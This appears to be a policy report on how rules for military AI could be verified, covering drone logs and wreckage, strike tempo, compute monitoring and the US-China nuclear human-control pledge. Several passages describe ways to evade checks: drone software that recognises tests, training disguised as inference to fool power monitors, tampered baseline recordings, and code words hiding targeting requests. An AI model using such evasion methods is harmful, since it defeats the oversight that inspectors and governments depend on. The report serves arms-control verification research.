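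Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells, as long as a person supervises them. For a warship, the useful record would cover who switched on automatic mode, when, and what targets that mode allowed.

They are much stricter about other attacks. The commander of such an attack would have to judge whether a target is lawful "without relying on machine assessment". Few armed forces that use decision-support systems could meet that standard. American forces use Maven Smart System, which combines about 170 sources of information, according to Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, speaking on the panel in Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. A more realistic rule would let officers use the software's assessment if they saw the evidence behind it and could reject the target. Inspectors could check this only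 if the logs also covered rejected targets, because records of attacks alone would not distinguish an officer who refuses a third of the software's suggestions from one who refuses none.

Altmann points out that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, and he expects the additions to cost very little compared with the weapons.

The loss of secrecy is harder to judge. A rival who stole the database of hashes could use the time stamps stored with them to count attacks and work out when they happened, so Gubrud and Altmann are slightly too optimistic when they say that a thief would get only gibberish. Inspectors could reduce the damage by collecting the hashes and time stamps late. Opening a record would reveal more, including how sharp the drone's cameras are. The record of a target found with Maven might expose intelligence sources, and the United States would probably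 not show it to anyone without an information barrier.

The scheme is also undeveloped. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control called it a first conceptual sketch in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* (Sauer, 2013), and in 2024 Altmann still wanted researchers to study systematically how states might cheat. He suggested that governments could try it before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A navy could even start alone. Its hashes would be a credible signal if the intermediary chose which records to open, but not if the navy did, since it would open only the good ones.

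### Inspecting the design

Inspectors could also examine a weapon before anyone uses it. This would be easy if states banned all uncrewed armed vehicles, because bomb bays and gun mounts are visible. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, according to Altmann, and they are unlikely to give them up. If remote control stays legal, inspectors have to distinguish remotely controlled drones from autonomous ones, and the two may differ only in their software.

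States could require every armed drone to have a working communication link, since a drone needs one to ask for approval in flight. An inspector can confirm that the link is there, but the drone may still attack without waiting for approval. TechSpot reported in 2025 that a Russian MS001 drone that had been shot down contained an Nvidia computer for identifying targets and a radio modem. Nobody could tell from those parts whether the drone needed permission to attack.

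A physical interlock would be better, such as a switch in the firing circuit that stays open until it receives a coded signal from the operator's key. If the switch is simple enough, the drone's main computer cannot override it, and inspectors can test a few drones at random. The owner could still wire around the switch after the inspectors leave, although anyone who captured the drone might find the extra wire. A computer at the control station could also send the code, which would satisfy Russia's idea of control by an "upper-level control system". An intact interlock would therefore show that the order came from outside the drone, but inspectors would need the console's records to learn whether a person gave it.

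In a witnessed test, the host might jam a drone's link to its operator, show it a target and let foreign officers watch whether it fires. They would learn much more if it fired than if it held fire, which would show only that it could do so that day, with that software. The drone could also be programmed to recognise a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were. They passed emissions tests for years but polluted more on the road.

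Updates make all these checks less reliable, since an owner can change the program as soon as inspectors leave. An honest state might also remove a safeguard by accident in a routine update. Updates complicate the armed forces' own reviews too, because they built their approval procedures around hardware that changes slowly. Some AI systems can keep learning after deployment, so their behaviour may change without an update. As Homeland Security News Wire points out, a certificate for such a weapon may mean less once the weapon meets conditions its testers never tried.

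Inspections would also reveal secrets. An engineer who examines a drone's radio link may learn which frequencies to jam. The host could let inspectors test the interlock without opening the radio, but the inspectors would then have to trust that the two were properly connected.

Developing an autonomous weapon may be harder to hide than owning one. Gubrud and Altmann expect that any such weapon good enough to matter would need extensive trials in fully autonomous mode. Russia's drone tests give this some support. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine had found their wreckage before anyone died. But Ukraine knew about the tests because the drones were landing on its territory, and it would have learned much less about trials on a range in Siberia.

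### Taking apart the Zaporizhzhia drone

The attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best example so far of what investigators can learn from wreckage. The New York Times based its account on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence, none of which is conclusive by itself.

| What investigators reported | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
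|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off by radio | A fibre-optic cable, or an antenna lost in the crash |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | No operator was receiving their video by radio | A cable |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and cameras | The drone could recognise objects | The computer may only have helped it navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way by itself | A drone flying to a fixed point would need these too |
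| Code for recognising certain kinds of target | It could choose what to hit | Outsiders have only the Ukrainian experts' word for what the code does |

A cable is one possible means of control, since Russia uses many drones steered through one. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian radio specialist, Serhii Beskrestnov, who said that fitting a cable to one type of drone would reduce its range and warhead size. A cable should also leave a spool or fibre behind, but neither Meduza nor The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions any.

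The code is the most important evidence because the other findings would also fit a drone that flew to a point someone had chosen before launch. Given the code and the lack of a link, the most likely explanation is that the drone chose its final target itself. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds some support. It reports that intercepted Russian drones of another type, the V2U, also lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and that observers had seen them select targets independently.

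Some doubt remains about which drone the evidence came from. The New York Times photographed the computers in two other drones but published no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage. Ukrainian officials said they had read the computer in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider says the computers came from other Russian drones. Nvidia's confirmation that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin is useful because Nvidia is not a party to the war, but the company could not say what the computer had been doing.

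Even if Ukraine's account is entirely correct, it is unclear whether the drone attacked without human approval. Operators had sent it to that petrol station. According to The Insider, it then searched for propane tanks, failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. Russia could say that whoever chose the station had approved the attack. Inspectors could not settle this by taking apart more drones, because they would need a rule on whether choosing a petrol station counts as approving an attack on a tank beside it.

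An examiner can study a weapon's wreckage without the owner's consent and without revealing any secrets. But this depends on luck. Russia had not encrypted the computer, and it could easily encrypt the next one or make it erase itself. The people who recover a weapon are also usually at war with its owner, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Ukraine could make its findings more convincing by letting neutral experts copy the computer's memory. It could also publish a hash of the memory as soon as it recovers a drone, which would let others detect any later changes to the contents, but not earlier ones.

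### The "Terminator" test

The evidence that Ukraine has used such weapons is very different. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, about a test roughly two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who described the test at an event organised by Ukraine's embassy in London.

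By his account, ten small drones flew three to five kilometres towards Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they attacked whatever they recognised as a target. The operators received no video and could not intervene.

Kokhanovskyy was not there. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) reports that no recording of the attacks exists and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. The Ukrainians sent piloted drones to the area afterwards, found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. According to *Potrjeno* (2026), an article on the Slovenian site Siol.net, the scene looked much like others where ordinary Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers. This part of the front was busy, so an ordinary drone could have killed some of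 these soldiers.

Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject, because he makes drones, though not the ones in the test, and thinks Ukraine should relax its rule that a person must verify the target at the last stage. But the story is a little more believable because it embarrasses a government that says it keeps people in control. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian major, Danylo Polozhukhno, who had no part in the test, as saying that his unit always keeps an operator in control. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out a test by another unit.

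Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has provided better evidence of Ukraine's intentions. According to Meduza, he said Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that independently select targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from those tests.

If both countries are held to the same standard, we can be fairly confident that Russia has used drones that choose their final target, while the Terminator deaths are plausible but unproven. The evidence differs partly because Ukraine could examine Russian drones on its own territory, while any wreckage from the Terminator test was probably on the Russian side of the front. Sealed logs would have helped in both cases, because each government would either have produced an operator's order for the attack or failed to.

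### What the pace of attacks can show

American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the 2026 war with Iran, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, which Task & Purpose confirmed was authentic. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes, which sounds too fast for anyone to have thought about each one.

It may not have been. If 100 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had 20 targets to review and 4.8 hours for each. The general formula is:

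**time per target = number of teams × length of the campaign ÷ number of targets**

Outsiders know how long the campaign lasted and how many targets there were, but not how many teams did the work. They would have to know that there were three or fewer teams to conclude that each target got less than ten minutes.

Officers may also have reviewed some targets before the war. Armed forces prepare lists of fixed targets, such as bases and radars, well in advance. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and many of those probably came from such lists, so officers may have had weeks or months to consider them.

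But one busy person could still be a bottleneck. Shanahan said that a human, usually a three-star commander, decides whether to hit the targets that others nominate. If one commander had approved all 2,000 targets during the 96 hours, working 16 hours a day, they would have spent less than two minutes on each on average, however long the staff had spent.

Averages also obscure the quickest decisions, which matter most. American forces made more than 13,000 strikes with help from AI over about 38 days, or one every 4.2 minutes. That average counts a strike on a radar station that officers chose months earlier the same as a strike on a person who has just emerged from a bunker. Shanahan said the whole process could take "single-digit minutes" for the second kind of target. He worried that pressure to find more targets could lead people to rubber-stamp them.

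The AI chief said in written testimony to a House committee in May that the technology had reduced the time it took to coordinate targeting in the region (Stanley, 2026). Officers could have used the time saved to think harder about each target or to strike more targets. Witnesses at the September hearing where Anna Mysyshyn questioned the value of an approval button also warned that AI leaves people less time to intervene, Military Times reported. The warning is sound as a description of the trend, but nobody has published figures for how long American officers spent on each target in Iran.

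Pace is better evidence when it exceeds what people can physically do. Altmann suggests looking for weapons that react too quickly for human control, or for swarms that split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could handle. The Council on Foreign Relations panel heard that one operator in Ukraine might control five or even ten drones at once. If 500 drones attacked separate targets at the same time and a rival knew from other intelligence that only a dozen operators were on duty, the rival could reasonably conclude that machines had chosen some of the targets.

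A rival can watch the pace of attacks without permission. A state that wanted to refute suspicions would have to publish how many people review targets, how long they take and how many targets they reject. An enemy could use some of this information to estimate how many targets would overwhelm the reviewers.

### Which methods suit which rules?

| Method | What inspectors observe | What it can prove | How it fails | Cost in secrecy |
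|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement logs | Records of orders and shots | That the record of an attack has not changed since it was sealed | Missing records, false records, jammed links | Low for hashes, high for opened records |
| Design inspection | Links, interlocks and wiring | That a weapon can receive an order, or needs one to fire | Later changes, or a computer that sends the order | Moderate to high |
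| Witnessed tests | Behaviour on one day | That a weapon can hold fire | Software that recognises the test, or an update | Moderate |
| Recovered weapons | Parts, memory and code | That nobody could intervene by radio, and sometimes how the weapon chose its target | Encryption, destruction, biased examiners | None that the owner can control |
| Pace of attacks | Number, timing and speed of strikes | That people could not have made every decision, in extreme cases | Unknown number of reviewers, targets approved earlier | None for the observer |

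The easiest rule to support would require every armed drone to be able to receive an order to stop. Inspectors could check samples for a working link, and a drone found without one would be good evidence of a breach. Russia would have trouble explaining the Zaporizhzhia drone under this rule, whoever had chosen its target. But the rule would do little to ensure that anyone used the link.

Checking a rule that a person must approve each attack by a remotely operated weapon requires interlocks that make it harder to fire without an order, logs that help to show who gave the order, and an independent list of attacks to reveal any that the state left out of the logs. Wreckage would help inspectors find unregistered weapons. Together, these measures could probably catch a navy that routinely ignored the rule, but not one that broke it a few times in a major battle.

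States could agree that crews may use automatic defences only against missiles, aircraft and drones, never against crewed boats. The log would have to record every change to the permitted targets. Survivors and damaged boats would provide some independent evidence of a violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to read the radar software.

The hardest rule to check is that officers must really consider the targets that software recommends. Logs could show that an officer approved 80 targets in an hour and rejected none, which would be good reason for suspicion, but they could not prove that an officer who spent ten minutes on each target was paying attention.

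Commanders could test whether officers catch bad targeting recommendations by planting errors. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. During exercises, a command could add known civilian buildings to its list of recommended targets and count how many the officers reject. If they approved 40 out of 50, their review would be a poor safeguard against mistaken strikes. The results would be useful to the command even if it kept them secret, and a government that wanted a rival to believe its promises could let foreign observers choose some of the buildings.

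## How could military use of large AI models be checked?

Building a large AI model leaves far more physical evidence than an officer's decision to approve a target does. A developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes a lot of compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they run.

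Suppose a training run needs 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, but might do 4 × 10^14 of useful work in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips needed is:

**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000**

A state would have to buy those chips, house them in a large building, cool them and supply them with tens of megawatts of electricity. Outsiders might notice each of these steps. By contrast, the software that recognises targets for a drone can run on one small module, like the Nvidia computers that Ukraine found in Russian drones.

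Monitoring compute therefore matters mainly for the large models that armed forces use to summarise intelligence, draft plans and recommend targets.

### Counting chips from the factory

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so a count of those chips could start with them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a government moved 29,000 registered chips to a hidden site, and inspectors asked to see a random one in every 1,000 chips on the register. They would almost certainly ask for at least one of the missing chips. The government could say that the chip was lost in transit, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that this excuse is plausible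 only if some chips do get lost.

The sample's reliability depends on how complete the register is, and governments would have to start the register with millions of chips already in use. Nobody outside China's government knows how many chips the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to the computing power of 2.8 million H100s, including chips it rents abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

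A companion ChinaTalk analysis started from how much computing China's AI services need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure depends on an assumption that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. The analysis gave a plausible range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since published an estimate of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews.

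Smuggling is one of the main reasons for the uncertainty. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk's own simulation for 2025 gave a middle estimate equivalent to 312,000 H100s. Even 17,500 H100s could complete the 10^26 run in about 165 days if one buyer collected them all. Most smuggled chips presumably go to many different companies, but a government could gather enough of them for a secret cluster without using any registered chips.

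### Measuring a data centre from above

Satellites can help fill gaps in the count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts. If Huawei's chips did as much useful work as the H100s in the example, the site could finish the 10^26 run in 36 days. The site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

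Without needing Huawei's permission, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings contained. Its power estimate was 286 megawatts for four buildings, one of them not yet running. This is at least reasonable, since estimates based on the site's electrical substation and backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts.

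Satellite images also show roughly when a building starts operating. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in the image, vapour condenses above the cooling towers, and cars appear outside.

Outside measurements can also contradict an owner's claims. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested the American site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, despite claims of a gigawatt of capacity.

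Analysts cannot see how many of Horinger's racks hold chips. Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of them do, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, Horinger would have the computing power of about 107,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. Two governments would have to agree on how to make such estimates before either could accuse the other of exceeding a limit.

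A government that expected to be watched by satellite could also build underground or spread a training run over many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Even a sharp image of Horinger does not show whether the Chinese military uses the site.

### Sampling a training run

To learn what the chips have been doing, inspectors need access to them or their records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system that would work like this:

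1. **Take snapshots.** At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding and stores a hash of it.
2. **Keep a record.** The owner saves the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. **Choose chips.** Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. **Recompute.** For each snapshot, the owner produces the record of the run that it came from. The two sides securely repeat parts of the training to check that the record would really have produced those weights.
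5. **Apply the rule.** If the record is genuine, inspectors can use it to determine how much compute the run used and whether its data broke any limits.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 5 × 10^25 operations, half the size of the example run. Any snapshot from the last 50 days of the run would then prove a breach. If a state uses 29,000 of its 100,000 chips for the run, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors who later examined seven of the 100,000 chips at random would have about a 91% chance of finding such a snapshot.

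A violator could train a large model with fewer chips by taking longer. Shavit calculated that about 4,000 H100s at full speed could complete a training run of slightly more than 10^26 operations in a year. If their owner had 100,000 chips in total, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs a tenth as large anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

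These small numbers are the strongest argument for monitoring large training runs. But they hold only if every chip in the run belongs to the stock that inspectors sample and has working logging. Many existing chips lack the security features Shavit's system requires. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit found no straightforward way to confirm that a chip is being used for such work, so some chips would have to be exempt, and military laboratories would be among the first to ask for exemptions.

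Recomputing is also difficult because the same training run can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for commercial customers that accepts small numerical differences. This tolerance is sensible when a customer suspects a supplier of cutting corners, but a government with skilled engineers might use it to pass off a false record. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

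### Watching a cluster at work

Inspectors could also monitor a cluster while it runs, using either security features built into the chips or separate devices attached to them. Some of the necessary features already exist. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties feed secret data into an agreed program and learn only the result. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

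That pilot involved a company that wanted the test to work. Rival states would have to trust chips that the other side might have designed, manufactured or tampered with. Even leading companies have trouble securing such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of them. Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

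Attached devices avoid some of these problems because inspectors can add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would be attached to every cable carrying information into or out of a data centre. Optical splitters would copy the traffic, and the device would record a hash of it. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand that the owner send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The aim is to make it infeasible to smuggle the results of secret work, such as a forbidden model, out of the data centre.

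Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small engineering team a few months, which is little work by the standards of arms control. The device would not help with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. It would also be less useful if a military ran its targeting software inside the same building, because the military would then have less need to send a model out.

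Power measurement is the method most developed in the laboratory. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from the current alone. Training was recognisable mainly because the power dips when the chip updates the model's weights.

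The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, testing each disguise against software that had learned from the others. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with brief updates to a small part of the model, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time until the researchers added a rule aimed at it. All the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A cheat whose disguise worked would therefore still need more chips or more time, which would give other inspectors more to find.

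Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) used a monitor that learned what the owner's declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, rather than one that learned to recognise training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

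That is an impressive result for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips, which neither experiment tested.

Kimpson also found a way to make the monitor miss hidden training. The sensor needs a recording of honest work for comparison, and the owner's chips have to produce it. In one test, inserting 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of that recording made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. It also raised fewer false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign of the tampering.

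Power sensors also involve the trade-off between transparency and security. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used such physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that better AI tools for analysing the evidence would help inspectors infer secrets as well as detect violations.

### Asking the people who work there

Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers require no new technology. They depend on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them, and large models have needed many people to build. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

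If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95%. For a team of 30, it would be 26%. AI now does much of the work of building AI, so secret projects may need fewer people than existing large AI models did.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet its true size stayed secret for years, which is a reason not to rely on such calculations. People on a secret military project are not independent of one another, because the same security service vets, watches and frightens them all. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reports and financial rewards. It is hard to imagine the Chinese military or the Pentagon allowing these for people who work on classified networks. Intelligence agencies would still recruit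 informants, but other countries would have to trust the agencies' accounts of what they learned.

### Which parts are ready?

| Method | What exists now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Public estimates of large sites | An agreed way to interpret images, and ways to find hidden sites |
| Chip tracking | Company sales figures and private estimates | A shared register that covers old and smuggled chips |
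| Snapshots and recomputing | A design, and related methods for commercial customers | Secure logging on chips, and tests that catch forged records |
| Secure chip features | Commercial versions and a pilot with a willing company | Chips that rivals can both trust, probably years away |
| Network taps | A design | A prototype, then attempts by experts to defeat it |
| Power sensors | Successful tests on single chips | Tests on whole clusters and against a determined state |
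| Interviews and whistleblowers | Long use in other fields | Access to military staff |

Baker and colleagues think the six main approaches could eventually back each other up, since a state would have to defeat all of them at once. But they expect states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Funding has been small for a problem of this size. One promising line of work, on devices that check or restrict what AI chips do, received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

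*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware methods on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and separately considers how they would suit domestic rules, bilateral agreements and treaties. The separation is useful because a method that is ready for domestic regulation may not be ready for an agreement between rival states. A regulator can fine a company that refuses access, whereas an American inspector in China would have only the access that China allowed.

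### Can inspectors tell targeting from logistics?

Rival states probably cannot check for military use by examining the hardware. Shavit points out that training a harmful model requires the same chips as training a beneficial one and differs at most in code and data. Gargiulo and Kulp's software has no category for military work. A naval model's chips would do much the same kind of calculation to draft an order for spare parts as to rank a list of targets.

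Aarne and Petrie considered chips that would lock themselves when used for military purposes. They concluded that a chip would have difficulty detecting even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

Compute monitoring was designed mainly to check rules about how developers train large models. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) considers a wider range of possible rules for military AI, including limits on the decisions it may make, such as whether to use force. To check such a limit, inspectors would have to know what people asked a model to do and what they did with the answer.

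Questions put to an AI model on a classified network, and the model's answers, may reveal spies, satellites and troop positions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a verification scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics when they examined possible agreements, and classified networks are a good reason for pessimism. Harack (2026) is more hopeful in *AI Verification*, arguing that new tools could make rules credible without requiring states to expose their secrets.

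With confidential computing, the two sides could agree on a program that reads a network's records in a sealed system and reports only whether any request involved targeting. They would first have to define targeting, which can be hard to separate from logistics. An analysis of which bridges an army's supply trucks depend on could help a military supply its own forces or choose targets to attack in an enemy's territory. The program would also have to detect code words, since an officer who knew about the check could call a target a delivery address. The network's owner could also avoid detection by keeping targeting requests on another network that the program doesn't read.

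Armed forces can also avoid the methods aimed at training by adapting a civilian model with a modest amount of military data, which needs far less compute than training a new one. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might want to verify limits on specialised military models, perhaps including restrictions on the use of weapons data. But they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and their methods are meant for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months.

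Once a model has been trained, someone can copy its weights without leaving a trace and run it on far fewer chips than training required. Monitoring under a treaty could therefore detect every large training run and still miss when a military starts using a civilian model.

Narrower claims would be easier to check. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biology laboratory that proves it is not training powerful models on dangerous data, without revealing what analysis it does instead. A military headquarters could similarly promise not to train models there, but most could honestly make that promise already, so it would do little to reassure anyone.

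### Rules that avoid the question

States could instead write rules that inspectors can check without knowing what each model is for.

States could **declare their military clusters**, listing the data centres that serve their armed forces and accepting a limit on their size. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* favours compute limits for military systems alone, because general limits could hurt innovation and the economy. It also suggests that compute may be more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally. That seems doubtful for weapons, since a drone that kills the wrong people may need only a tiny model.

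Militaries could also easily move their work to a civilian data centre, since American and Chinese forces already use commercial models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how an early system of nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. AI inspectors would face the same problem with sites that were visible but nominally civilian. Declared clusters would still show how much computing each military openly depends on.

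States could also create **exclusion zones**, where they promise not to run large models. Inspectors could search a command post for racks of chips, but they would also have to check its communication lines, because officers could send questions to a model hundreds of miles away. The US Navy is unlikely to accept such a zone aboard its warships, because it plans to run these models there.

A zone could instead confine civilian models to civilian data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip so that a model could run only on approved devices. A government could then show that its civilian models were not secretly running in military systems. This addresses the copying problem better than any other proposal, but only for models that developers train on such devices and never release. The weights of many capable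 models are already public, and either military can download them.

A **limit on total computing capacity** removes the need to distinguish military from civilian use. Aarne and Petrie think tracking the chip supply would be enough to check it, without new security features in the chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, has proposed a similar limit as an export control. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that he wanted to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. China would be very unlikely to agree to that ratio in a treaty.

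Any cap would restrict hospitals and businesses as well as armed forces, just as the hypothetical ban on all motor vehicles would restrict more than tanks. It would also be hard to enforce with present evidence. If the limit were 3 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's range for China would be consistent with both full compliance and a large violation. Even a well-enforced cap would leave more than enough chips for military models, because the 29,000 chips in the example are only about 1% of China's estimated total.

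Advance warning may be a more realistic aim. The War on the Rocks essay argues that warning is a weaker agreement than a cap but makes surprise less harmful while letting both sides continue development. The United States and China could tell each other about new data centres above a certain size, and about training runs above 10^26 operations that they intend for military use. Neither could reliably detect a military run that the other had declared civilian, but a very large site would be hard to hide during construction. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and satellite images showed the first building in operation in June 2025, so observers had about 20 months to ask about the site's purpose.

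## Could a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions be checked?

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made a promise that could not be checked with satellites or power sensors. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

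The American version of the sentence comes from a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes the Chinese version, in which the two presidents stress the need for human control, "instead of AI", over the decision. The difference could matter because a launch system that followed simple fixed rules would violate the American version but arguably not the Chinese one.

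Both versions cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither defines human control, limits the AI-generated information a leader may receive beforehand, or sets up a way to raise a suspected breach. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the statement as a basic principle to build on. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

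### How the two governments arrived at one sentence

The idea began as a minor item in American policy. In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restricting AI's part in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States rule out letting AI make those decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he recalls that people at the Pentagon found his suggestion weird. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, almost because they had bigger things to argue about. In the review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

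American diplomats then spent about two years seeking a matching statement from China. They still had none when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first formal US-China talks on AI, in Geneva the following May, probably did not cover the subject, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Sullivan would not say why China had changed its position.

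Pranay Vaddi, the other official in the interview, worked on arms control at the White House. He counts the matching sentences as a win but would not call them an agreement. He also notes that the text is much simpler than the American policy.

Britain and France had already accepted the broader wording in a 2022 working paper for the UN, in which they and the United States promised human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The paper did not mention AI. Britain has also promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

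The American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it sets no penalty. A bipartisan bill from 2023 would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

### Where they stand in 2026

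Sullivan admitted in 2024 that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance it would keep the promise. Neither government appears to have withdrawn the promise since. The unwritten Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 would also cover a nuclear launch, since Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". But according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The narrower 2024 sentence is still better evidence of what both governments have accepted.

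Their votes at the UN are less encouraging. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed that December, demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained.

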